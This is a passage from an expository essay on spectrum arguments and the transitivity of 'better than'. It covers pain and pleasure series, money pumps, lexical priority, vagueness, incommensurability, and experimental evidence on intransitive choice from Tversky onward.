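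A cycle within one fixed set of options would be more damaging, because whatever someone chose, another available option would be better. Handfield says it is then unclear how value could guide choice. Temkin himself shows how much ordinary reasoning depends on transitivity. A buyer with a shortlist of seven cars can find the best one in six comparisons by discarding the worse car each time and comparing the better one with the next. If transitivity fails, a car discarded early may be better than the one left at the end.

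People can give up transitivity and still have some guidance about which option to choose. According to *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, there are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best overall, whether or not "better than" is transitive.

### A good life that is worse than one that is not good

Nebel argues that people who accept the cycle in the pain series face a worse problem than intransitivity. He mixes pleasure and pain in a new row of lives:

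| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 101 million years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, almost ecstasy | 16.8 million years, almost as mild as in Z |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 33.6 million years, mild |

From A to Z, each life has half as many years of pleasure as the one before and twice as many years of pain, but the pleasure is slightly more intense and the pain slightly milder. Because the changes in intensity are so slight, each life seems worse than the one before. But someone who agrees with Rachels will judge that Z is better than A, since no amount of mild pleasure seems as good as enough ecstasy, and no amount of mild pain seems as bad as enough agony. For the same reasons, they should judge that A is a bad life and Z a good one.

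So one life in the row is the first good one, and it is worse than the life before it, which is not good. Nebel thinks this is impossible, because any life better than a good life must also be good. He calls this the goodness principle. A matching badness principle holds that anything worse than something bad is also bad. The argument uses these principles instead of transitivity.

Temkin rejects a similar principle about hair. In a series of heads, each might have many more hairs than the one before, spread slightly less evenly. Each would seem hairier than the one before, but the final head would have a bald patch six inches across. Temkin suggests that a bald head can be hairier than a hairy one, because "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. Nebel replies that if extra hair makes a head hairier, it should also help to determine whether the head is hairy.

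Nebel supports the goodness principle by considering what people want. Suppose someone wants one outcome and prefers a second to it, but does not want the second. This seems much harder to understand than cyclic preferences, which people may have.

An opponent of transitivity can still reject the goodness principle. Suppose a good life is one that is better than a neutral life, such as one spent entirely unconscious. The principle is then the claim that if one life is better than a second, and the second is better than the neutral life, the first is also better than the neutral life. That is an instance of transitivity, so the opponent has no reason to accept it. But they must then say that a life can be better than a good one yet no better than permanent unconsciousness, which is harder to believe than a cycle among pains.

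They could also say that a life is good or bad only relative to a standard, just as someone can be tall for a child but short for a basketball player. Nebel replies that the problem returns once we fix a standard. If we compare each life in the row with a world with no conscious beings, some lives still seem better than that world and others worse.

### Money pumps and how to avoid them

People who accept cycles also face the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A pays for three swaps and ends up with the stamp she started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments against the objections that she could look ahead or stick to a plan, and that the arguments prove too much.

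She can stop the basic money pump by looking ahead. Suppose she starts with A and each swap costs ten cents. She knows that if she ever holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A again and thirty cents poorer, so she pays to swap A for C and stops there. She has spent ten cents and has a stamp she prefers to A.

*Money Pump with Foresight* points out that the dealer can respond by being persistent. Suppose the dealer will visit exactly three times, whatever she does, and each time will offer, for a small fee, the stamp she prefers to the one she then holds. On the last visit she will accept. If she holds A on the second visit, she will end up with C if she refuses and B if she accepts. She prefers B to C, so she accepts. On the first visit, when she holds A, she will end up with B if she refuses and A if she accepts. She prefers A to B, so she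 accepts, and ends up paying three fees for the stamp she already had.

This reasoning, called backward induction, starts from the last visit and works backwards. It assumes she would keep trusting her own rationality even after making a choice that no rational person would make. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids that assumption with a pump in which the choice reached by backward induction always ends the dealings.

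In one such pump, the collector owns stamp A, and the dealer offers to go away for ten cents. If she refuses, the dealer will offer her B for A and leave if she accepts. If she refuses that too, the dealer will offer her C for A and then leave. She would accept C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would then leave her with B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of ten cents, so she pays the dealer to go away, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

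She could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. But she would have to refuse to trade A for C even though she prefers C, much as Quinn's self-torturer has to stop where he planned even though he prefers to go one step further. Handfield considers this a radical way to defend cycles because it means people sometimes ought to choose against their preferences.

Handfield notes that money pumps can also exploit people who merely have gaps in their preferences, which gives some force to the objection that money pump arguments prove too much. But those people can protect themselves with a modest extra rule, such as keeping what they have when neither option is better. Someone with cyclic preferences cannot use that rule, because they always prefer one option to the other.

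Pummer defends transitivity but thinks that arguments of the money-pump type fail. Even a successful pump would show only that something is wrong with the twenty-five comparisons between neighbours and the direct judgement taken together, not whether the mistake is about Y and Z, A and Z, or another pair.

### Accepting the conclusion

One can also keep transitivity and accept that 33.6 million years of mild pain are worse than a year of agony. Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, accept the parallel conclusion about populations. In the numerical example above, each round multiplied total welfare by 1.6, so after twenty rounds it was about 12,000 times as large as in A. Total utilitarians must therefore say the last population is much better than A.

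People who accept the conclusion of a spectrum argument can explain why it seems wrong by arguing that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Knutsson (2016), in an introduction to the debate, attributes this view to several philosophers, including Alastair Norcross and John Broome. The suspicion is reasonable, since 33.6 million years, for example, is about a hundred times as long as our species has existed. But Parfit replies that people can understand the claim that no number of mediocre lives would be better, even if they cannot imagine the numbers.

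Distrust of large numbers also does not clearly favour the local judgements over the direct one. Near the end of the pain series, people compare 16.8 million years with 33.6 million. That may be easier than the direct judgement, because one period is twice as long as the other. But they must also assume that doubling 16.8 million years matters as much, in proportion, as doubling one year.

Temkin's examples show what follows for people who consistently add up welfare. They must accept that if enough people each got one lick of a lollipop, their pleasure would outweigh an innocent person's years of agony and lonely death, and that a long enough existence with no more pleasure than an oyster could feel would be better for someone than a million years of a flourishing human life.

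### Giving the greater pain priority

Someone who keeps transitivity but rejects such conclusions can hold that no amount of a lesser bad outweighs a sufficient amount of a greater one. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words, where second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. Knutsson distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, any amount of the greater bad is worse than any amount of the lesser one, so a second of agony would be worse than a million years of hangnail pain. The weak version requires only that some amount of the greater bad, perhaps a year of agony, is worse than any amount of the lesser one.

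We can represent the strong version by giving each outcome a pair of numbers. In Knutsson's example, an outcome with two serious bads and four minor ones is (−2, −4), and another with one serious bad and five minor ones is (−1, −5). The first outcome is worse because −2 is lower than −1, and the minor bads would matter only if the first numbers were equal. The resulting ranking is transitive.

The difficulty is that priority must begin somewhere on the list. Suppose a year at intensity 100 is worse than any length of time at intensity 1. Then some intensity below 100, say 50, is the first on the way down at which no length of time is as bad as that year. Some length of time at 51 is therefore at least as bad as the year at 100 and, by transitivity, worse than any length of time at 50.

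Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. The difference between 51 and 50 is barely perceptible, yet no difference in duration can make up for it. A pain that lasts for decades would be worse than a barely milder one that lasts for billions of years.

The formula i × t/(1 + t) produces this result by limiting how much duration can matter. Fifty-one years of pain at intensity 51 has a badness of 50.02, and fifty-one million years of it has a badness just under 51. Making the pain last a million times as long therefore adds less than one unit of badness, though it seems obvious that the longer pain is vastly worse.

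Pummer illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. You can take one of two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, if the coin lands heads you die at once, and if it lands tails you endure a long period of pain before dying. In the second, you get to eat a candy bar before dying on heads, but the period of pain on tails is longer. If that pain lasts long enough, the first gamble is surely better.

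The formula can imply the opposite. If the pain in the first gamble has an intensity of 10 and lasts for 999 years, its badness is 9.99, and extra years can never add more than 0.01. If eating the candy bar is worth 0.02, the second gamble is better no matter how long its pain lasts.

Defenders of lexical priority could instead give the small difference in intensity unlimited weight, without limiting the importance of duration. Knutsson cites the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, who thinks that priority begins where mere discomfort (such as a hangnail) becomes real pain (such as a broken bone). This is a natural place for the change, but a slight difference in intensity must still outweigh any difference in duration there, unless the boundary is vague. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz is not troubled by priority between neighbours on the spectrum.

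Pummer shows that we cannot avoid hypersensitivity just by giving up transitivity. Suppose we compare every pain with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture are clearly worse than two. Suppose also that whenever some length of pain at one intensity is worse than those two years, so is some longer pain at the next intensity down. Working down the finite list, we find, without using transitivity, that some length of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

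So anyone who denies that hangnail pain could ever be worse than two years of torture must reject that assumption for some pair of neighbours. Enough pain at the higher intensity would be worse than the torture, but no amount at the lower one would be. Temkin could reply that we use different standards when we compare a pain with torture than when we compare neighbours. He would then have to explain why extra years can outweigh a slight difference in intensity when we compare the neighbours with each other, but not when we compare each with the torture.

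## Vagueness: when no single step is clearly wrong

Anyone who denies that hangnail pain could be worse than torture, however long it lasts, will struggle to say at what intensity extra years stop making up for a further drop. People have the same trouble saying at what height someone becomes "tall", so spectrum arguments may go wrong in the same way as other arguments that depend on vague words.

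Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line. The first is 2.5 metres tall, and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the person before. The first person is clearly tall. A millimetre cannot make the difference between tall and not tall, so the second person is tall too, and therefore the third. After 999 such steps, it follows that the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall. This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Philosophers agree that it fails because "tall" is vague, but they disagree about how vagueness makes it fail.

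Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that some spectrum arguments fail for the same reason. The two kinds of argument have different forms. A sorites argument applies a word to one thing at a time:

- x₀ is tall.
- If xᵢ is tall, then xᵢ₊₁ is tall.
- So xₙ is tall.

A spectrum argument compares two things at a time:

- xᵢ₊₁ is better than xᵢ, for every i.
- "Better than" is transitive.
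- So xₙ is better than x₀.

Parfit concluded that objections to sorites arguments are irrelevant to spectrum arguments, because a sorites argument depends on each small change making no difference, whereas a spectrum argument depends on each change making things better or worse. Rachels reasons in much the same way.

Temkin objects that the comparison gets the direction wrong. The people in the line get shorter and shorter, so it is no surprise that the last one is not tall. In a series of improvements, each option is better than the one before, yet the last is supposed not to be better than the first. A comparable line would have people getting taller and taller but end with someone short.

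Comparisons can be vague, although "taller than" seems precise even though "tall" is not. Thomas points out that it can be unclear which of two heads is hairier, for example if one has more hairs and the other has them more evenly spread. Silk, in *Comparative Vagueness*, argues that a comparison can be vague even when it is clear what to measure and how, because it may be unclear how much of a property makes a difference, such as how much extra salt makes a soup tastier.

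### "Ecstatic" and "outdoes"

Thomas answers all three philosophers with a spectrum argument that is a sorites argument in another form. Suppose pleasures come in 101 intensities, from 110 (ecstatic) down to 10 (barely noticeable). "Ecstatic" is vague, so we can build a sorites argument with it. Intensity 110 is ecstatic, and lowering the intensity by one point cannot stop a pleasure from being ecstatic, so intensity 10 is ecstatic too.

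Thomas then defines one pleasure as "outdoing" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. For a pleasure of constant intensity, the total is the intensity multiplied by the duration. This relation is transitive because "at least as long" and "greater" are both transitive.

Now take a series of 101 pleasures. The first has intensity 110 and lasts one hour, and each later one is a point less intense and lasts twice as long. The second therefore has a total intensity of 109 × 2 = 218, compared with 110 for the first. Totals keep rising throughout the series, so whether a pleasure outdoes the one before depends only on how long each is ecstatic:

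- If both intensities are ecstatic, the later pleasure is ecstatic for twice as long, so it outdoes the earlier one.
- If neither is ecstatic, both pleasures contain zero hours of ecstasy. The later one has the greater total, so it again outdoes the earlier one.
- If only the earlier intensity is ecstatic, the later pleasure contains less ecstasy and does not outdo the earlier one, however long it lasts.

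Each pleasure is better than the one before only if no step goes from an ecstatic intensity to a non-ecstatic one, which is what the sorites argument for "ecstatic" assumes. The conclusions also match, because the last pleasure is better than the first only if intensity 10 is ecstatic.

Whatever is wrong with the sorites argument must therefore be wrong with the spectrum argument. Yet the spectrum argument has the features that Parfit, Rachels and Temkin appeal to. Each step is a claim that neighbours in the series differ, and the series seems to move through greater and greater pleasures to one that is not greater than the first. So these features cannot show that vagueness is irrelevant.

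The example does not show that "better than" works like "outdoes", and Thomas does not claim that it does. But he also argues that every spectrum argument contains a sorites argument. In the case of the worker whose week keeps growing, we can call a week "worthwhile" if it is better for the worker than a 40-hour week. A 41-hour week is worthwhile. If a week is worthwhile, so is a week one hour longer, because it is better still. So an 80-hour week is worthwhile. This argument has the same form as the one about tall people, and it seems just as hard to say which week is the first that isn't worthwhile.

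Some philosophers say that a word is vague whenever it gives rise to an argument like this. On that definition "worthwhile" is vague, and "better than" must be the source of its vagueness. The argument has less force against Rachels, because the step from one worthwhile week to the next relies on transitivity. He rejects transitivity, so he can reject that step without appealing to vagueness.

### A hundred places to draw the line

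Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness that explains how an argument can fail even though none of its steps is false. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. According to the theory, a claim is true if it holds under all of them, false if it holds under none, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 acceptable ways to make "ecstatic" precise, each drawing the line between a different pair of neighbouring intensities. The strictest counts only an intensity of 110 as ecstatic, and the most generous counts every intensity above 10. Each step in the series of pleasures then fails on just one of the 100 cut-offs, the one that falls between the two pleasures compared.

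| Claim | Cut-offs on which it holds |
|---|---|
| A given pleasure outdoes the one before | 99 |
| The first ten steps are all improvements | 90 |
| The 51st pleasure outdoes the first | 50 |
| All hundred steps are improvements | 0 |
| The last pleasure outdoes the first | 0 |

No single step is false, since each holds on 99 cut-offs. But the claim that every step is an improvement is false, because on each cut-off some step is not an improvement. Thomas calls the steps "nearly true" and suggests that this is why they are so convincing. People may find it hard to tell a nearly true claim from a true one. Usually this does little harm, because a conclusion drawn from a few nearly true claims is also nearly true, but a conclusion drawn from a hundred of them can be false.

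The figures also provide a reply to Temkin's objection about direction. The second pleasure outdoes the first on 99 cut-offs, the third on 98, and the number falls by one at each step until it reaches zero. In this sense the series moves steadily towards a pleasure that does not outdo the first, even though each pleasure seems greater than the one before.

Nobody would call intensity 11 ecstatic, so a more realistic example might have only twenty cut-offs, all among the borderline cases. Each of the twenty borderline steps would then hold on 19 of the 20 cut-offs, and the other eighty steps would hold on all of them. The last pleasure would still be better than the first on none of them.

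Supervaluationism implies that some intensity is ecstatic while the next one down is not, because this is true on every cut-off. Supervaluationists add that no particular pair can truly be said to mark the line. Many people find that hard to accept, but Thomas replies that anyone who explains "tall" in this way has already accepted it.

The philosopher Christopher Knapp applied vagueness to the pain series. Suppose pains run from 600 (very intense) to 1 (very mild). Suppose also that extra time can make up for a small difference in intensity but not for a difference in kind, and that pains around 300 are borderline cases. It may then be indeterminate whether 301 and 300 differ in kind, and so whether a much longer pain at 300 would be worse than a short one at 301. Temkin replies that the two pains clearly differ only slightly in intensity, and that this is enough for the usual trade-off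 to apply.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson objects that a slight difference can make a difference in kind, just as a pinch of coriander can ruin a dinner for some people. This shows that Temkin's reply is too quick. But a person who hates coriander can taste the pinch, whereas nothing striking seems to happen between 301 and 300, and Andersson needs the vagueness to explain why.

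### "Almost better"

Even without vagueness, a step can fail to be an improvement because the two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz's introduction describes a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than only one of them.

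In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius quotes an example from Parfit. Suppose that for you, life as a writer would be no better than life as a doctor, and life as a doctor would be no better than life as a slightly less successful writer. The more successful writing career would still be better than the less successful one, so "not better than" is not transitive.

Parfit used this idea against the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose each population in a series is larger than the one before and has slightly worse lives. Parfit suggested that neighbouring populations are at most "imprecisely equally good", which would allow the last population to be worse than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) interpret imprecise equality as incommensurability in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*.

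Hájek and Rabinowicz think this is essentially right, but that it doesn't explain why people feel fairly sure that each larger population is better than the one before, or why, if they are mistaken, they all make the same mistake. People who compare Einstein's genius with Bach's, by contrast, often feel at a loss or drawn both ways.

Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that incommensurability comes in degrees. People can reasonably weigh things such as quality and quantity differently, so there are many permissible orderings of the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and "almost better" if nearly all do. For example, Einstein and Bach are incommensurable as geniuses, but Einstein may be almost a greater genius than Schumann, and he was a greater genius than Salieri. People can easily mistake "almost better" for "better", which would explain why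 their errors are all in the same direction.

They illustrate this with four populations of music lovers. A number of people spend their lives listening to Bach, a larger number listen to Strauss, a still larger number to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. All the permissible orderings agree that at some point music turns into muzak, and that no number of extra listeners can make up for this. They disagree about where it happens:

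| Rank | Only the band is muzak | Kenny G and the band are muzak | Only Bach is music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| 2 | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| 3 | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| 4 | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Strauss ranks above Bach in two of the three orderings, Kenny G above Strauss in two, and the band above Kenny G in two. But Bach ranks above the band in all three. If two thirds counts as "nearly all", each population is almost better than the one before, even though the last is worse than the first.

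Majority votes can form cycles in the same way, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. If three voters ranked the populations as in the table, a majority would prefer each later population to the one before it, and all three would prefer the first to the last, even though none of them would have cyclic preferences.

Two thirds is a weak standard for "almost", but longer series can meet a stricter one. If Hájek and Rabinowicz's recipe is applied to 101 options and 100 orderings, each option after the first ranks above the one before it on 99 of the orderings, but the first option ranks above the last on all 100.

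A supervaluationist could use the same 100 orderings as acceptable ways of making "better" precise. When the orderings disagree about two neighbours, on a supervaluationist account that rules out incommensurability, one is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. According to Hájek and Rabinowicz, neither is better in such a case, and a person may prefer either. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome defends the view that these are cases of vagueness, though he says his two general arguments for it are not conclusive.

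### Neighbours that no amount of time can settle

*Incommensurability and Vagueness in Spectrum Arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz, 2018) objects to both approaches. Suppose it is indeterminate whether fifty years of pain at intensity 50 are worse than twenty-five years at intensity 51. A defender of the spectrum argument can make the milder pain last longer. If a million years at intensity 50 would definitely be worse, the series can continue from there.

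The series stops for good only if, at some step, the comparison stays indeterminate however long the milder pain lasts. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical indeterminacy. An account based on incommensurability similarly needs radical incommensurability, where no increase in duration makes the milder pain worse than the more intense one.

One of their two reasons for doubting that there is radical indeterminacy is that a large enough difference in duration might always overcome a vague boundary in intensity. They admit that they have no firm intuition about this, and it isn't true of every relation. It fails for "outdoes" in the series of pleasures, because on a cut-off that falls between a pleasure and its predecessor, making the pleasure longer never helps it to outdo the predecessor. But this follows from how Thomas defined "outdoes", and ordinary judgements about pain may not work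 that way.

Their other, more troubling reason is that supervaluationism does not remove what Pummer calls hypersensitivity, because every acceptable way of making "worse" precise still puts a sudden change between two barely different pains. Handfield and Rabinowicz find this counterintuitive even if it is indeterminate where the change occurs. Hájek and Rabinowicz's account has the same feature, since they accept that any permissible ordering that is transitive and has no gaps must contain such a change.

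Andersson agrees that this is strange but thinks that giving up transitivity would be stranger. Rabinowicz also defends radical incommensurability in a later paper, *Can Parfit’s Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*. He grants that it is highly unusual, but argues that if it is reasonable, though not compulsory, to see a crucial loss of quality between two neighbours, then people may permissibly prefer either one, however large the quantities are. Yet in *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments* (2026), Andersson argues that appeals to incomparability and similar relations do not give a satisfying answer.

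Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks that Parfit needed neither vagueness nor incommensurability. Parfit's premise says only that for any population there is a better one with slightly worse lives. The decreases could keep shrinking, as in Voorhoeve and Binmore's series of pains, so that lives never become barely worth living. Broome considers the stronger premise that would rule this out indefensible. His solution does not apply to the worker's forty-one weeks, because that chain does reach 80 hours.

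### What a confident answer can mean

Suppose the worker wants to keep a life outside work, but it is vague how many hours of work would leave too little time for it. There are forty acceptable places to draw the line, one at each extra hour. An extra hour for $50 is worth taking unless it crosses the line, and no amount of pay makes up for crossing it.

By the worker's own standards, 57 hours are then better than 56 on 39 of the forty cut-offs. If asked to choose between them, the worker will probably say "57" without much hesitation, and will answer just as confidently at every other step. But 44 hours are better than 40 on only 36 cut-offs, 60 hours are better than 40 on only twenty, and 80 hours are better than 40 on none.

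If each answer means "better", it follows that the worker wants an 80-hour week, but this does not follow if each answer means only "better on nearly every reading". If each of n steps fails on at most a fraction ε of the readings, then all n steps hold together on at least 1 − nε of them. The conclusion also holds on those readings, because each reading is transitive. No stronger guarantee is possible in general. Here ε is 1/40, or 2.5%, so with four steps the conclusion must hold on at least 90% of readings, but with forty steps there is no guarantee that it holds on any.

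Smaller steps do not help. If the employer offered the extra work in half-hours, there would be 80 possible places to draw the line, and each step would hold on 79 of the 80 readings. The worker could answer each question more confidently than before, but the 80 answers together would still not guarantee anything about how 80 hours compares with 40.

The exceptions must have some weight, though. If each step failed on less than a fortieth of the readings, at least one reading would support all forty steps and therefore the conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz note a similar limit in models with infinitely many orderings. If "almost better" means that the exceptions have no weight, the relation becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

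Even without vagueness, there is reason to doubt that every step is correct. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2014), Handfield lists twelve unpleasant experiences, each milder but longer than the one before, from a month of excruciating torture, through food poisoning and migraine, to years of discomfort from a mosquito bite. Saying that each experience is better than the next involves eleven comparisons, whereas judging the first directly against the last involves only one, between two very different things. Handfield therefore considers the claim about every step the easiest to doubt. Someone can be 95% sure of each of the eleven comparisons and still be only 45% sure that all of them are correct.

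The local answers cannot show which kind of worker gave them, because a worker for whom every extra hour is better on every reading would also say yes forty times. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that people may feel a slight hesitation when an option is only almost better, but a record of yes-or-no answers would omit it, and the worker might not notice it either.

Comparisons between options that are further apart would be more informative. If the worker becomes steadily less sure when comparing 40 hours with 50, 60 and 70, this counts against the stepwise conclusion. It does not show that vagueness is the reason, because Temkin would also expect the answers to change. He thinks people use different standards when they compare options that are far apart.

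In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) ask what someone should choose when one option is almost better than another. If 99 of 100 permissible orderings favour an option, it seems one ought to choose it. But then the spectrum argument can be restated in terms of what to choose. Each option is more worth choosing than the one before, so the last is apparently more worth choosing than the first.

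One possible reply is that "take the almost better option" is good advice for a single choice but not for every choice in a chain. If the worker followed it forty times, they would end up with an 80-hour week, which is worse than the original 40 hours on every reading. But someone choosing between 56 and 57 hours, with no further offers to come, could follow it safely.

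## Similarity: what comparing neighbours leaves out

The worker can choose 57 hours over 56 without weighing pay against free time. The two weeks leave almost the same free time and the longer one pays $50 more, so the worker takes the money. This is similarity-based judgement, a mental shortcut in which someone compares two options by ignoring any respect in which they are nearly alike. It can produce cycles of preference even when nothing about the options is vague.

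Voorhoeve and Binmore take their account of the shortcut from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. For options that differ in two respects, it has three stages:

1. Look for dominance. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. Look for similarity. If the options are similar in only one respect, ignore that respect and choose the option that is better in the other.
3. If neither stage has settled the choice, use some other criterion.

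Suppose an employer scores three job applicants and counts scores as similar if they differ by no more than 1. At the third stage, the employer picks the more intelligent applicant.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

No applicant dominates another, because the more intelligent one always has less experience. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer looks only at experience and prefers X. For the same reason, the employer prefers Y to Z. But X and Z differ by 2 in intelligence and by 4 in experience, so the employer ignores neither difference. The employer then moves to the third stage and chooses Z, who is more intelligent. The employer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

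Voorhoeve and Binmore explain that people might use such a procedure anyway because comparing pay with pay and hours with hours is easier than deciding how much pay an hour is worth. The shortcut also does little harm in most situations, because nobody has arranged the options to exploit it.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

The psychologist Amos Tversky did arrange options in that way. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

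| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between a and e by the chance of winning.

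Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles twenty times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

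Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and every violation of transitivity was in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student explained that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Changing the spacing of the gambles made the predicted pattern less common. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he cut the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10.

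In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions said that ability mattered most. Tversky again started with 36 students and kept the 15 who tended to ignore small differences in ability. He then gave each of them five new applicants, spaced to suit how large a difference in ability that student seemed to ignore.

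These students chose the less able but more stable and sociable applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours, but in only 2 of 45 choices between the first and last applicants. Their choices formed a cycle in about 31% of all sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% Tversky would have expected from inconsistent answers alone.

None of the students realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it. One who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that would produce such choices, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

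### Noise, changes of mind and cycles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are, and he selected people who seemed likely to have them. Later researchers have mostly argued about whether his students had cyclic preferences at all, since people who face the same choice repeatedly often give different answers.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show how choices can form a cycle without any cyclic preference. A student lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places, and she always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and from nearest to farthest the places rank ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is a majority cycle like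 Condorcet's, though her ranking is transitive every day.

A stricter test allows for such changes. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If their ranking is transitive each time they choose, both preferences must hold at least 80% of the time, so they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Someone who chooses A over C only 70% of the time fails the test, even though their majority choices are transitive. In general, the sum of the first two percentages minus the third cannot exceed 100%. The adviser passes, because 67 + 67 − 33 is about 100.

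By this test, Regenwetter and colleagues found a clear violation in only one of Tversky's eight students, with another on the borderline. They then repeated his experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using prizes adjusted for inflation, and found one clear violation.

But passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person whose preferences form one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and a transitive ranking the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out in the percentages, so the person passes both the strict test and the test by majority choices.

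Researchers who fit explicit models of cyclic choice have found more cycles. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020) reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambling experiment. They fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, and concluded that many individuals violated transitivity in predictable ways.

In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four of the replications, covering 116 people in all. A model that predicts majority cycles fitted best for 34 of them (about 29%) by one statistical method and 41 (about 35%) by another. On the stricter test, the figures were 16% and 23%. Screening had removed 26 of the 116 before the main experiments, so nobody knows whether those 26 had cycles. In the three studies that tested everyone, a model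 with majority cycles fitted best for 24 or 31 of the 77 participants, depending on the method.

Some of these cycles were also predictable from a person's other choices. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest or a separate set of choices to predict who would have cycles. A model with cycles then fitted best for about two thirds of the 29 people they picked out, but for only four or five of the 31 others they could check, a difference that random slips would not produce.

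Birnbaum separates slips from changes of mind by asking each question twice within a session. If the two answers differ, he treats one of them as a slip, because people are unlikely to change their preferences so quickly. Someone who slips with probability e on each answer will contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of the pairs of answers disagree, e is 0.1. A difference that persists from one session to another can then count as a change of preference.

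His participants chose between lotteries of a kind that Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had designed to produce cycles. Each lottery has three equally likely prizes, for example:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, whatever happens
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

Lottery X pays more than Y two times in three, and Y pays more than Z two times in three, but Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even if they don't ignore small differences.

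Twenty-two people answered each of Birnbaum's questions 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed. So real changes of mind and real cycles both occur, and we can't tell from a majority cycle alone which is responsible.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to test whether noise explains cycles in people's choices. People are slower and less consistent when they find two options almost equally good, so cycles caused by noise should usually include a slow choice. In one dataset, 54% of the apparent violations of transitivity involved only fast choices, and in another, 90% did. The most frequent cycles involved a series of small trade-offs, such as accepting a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance,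 followed by one large trade-off in the opposite direction. The second dataset is also one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

A fast answer is probably not random, but it may still come from a shortcut. This matters for *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018), which describes a person by two rankings. The first covers only the comparisons the person is sure of, and is transitive but may have gaps. The second covers every choice between two options and may contain cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' results suggest that quick answers can contain cycles too, so keeping only those answers may not recover the first ranking.

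On this evidence, a substantial minority of people probably have stable cycles in tasks designed to produce them. The share is perhaps a sixth to a third among people facing Tversky's gambles, depending on the test. We can infer little from these figures about everyday choices, where nobody has spaced the options so carefully.

### Counting small differences for too little

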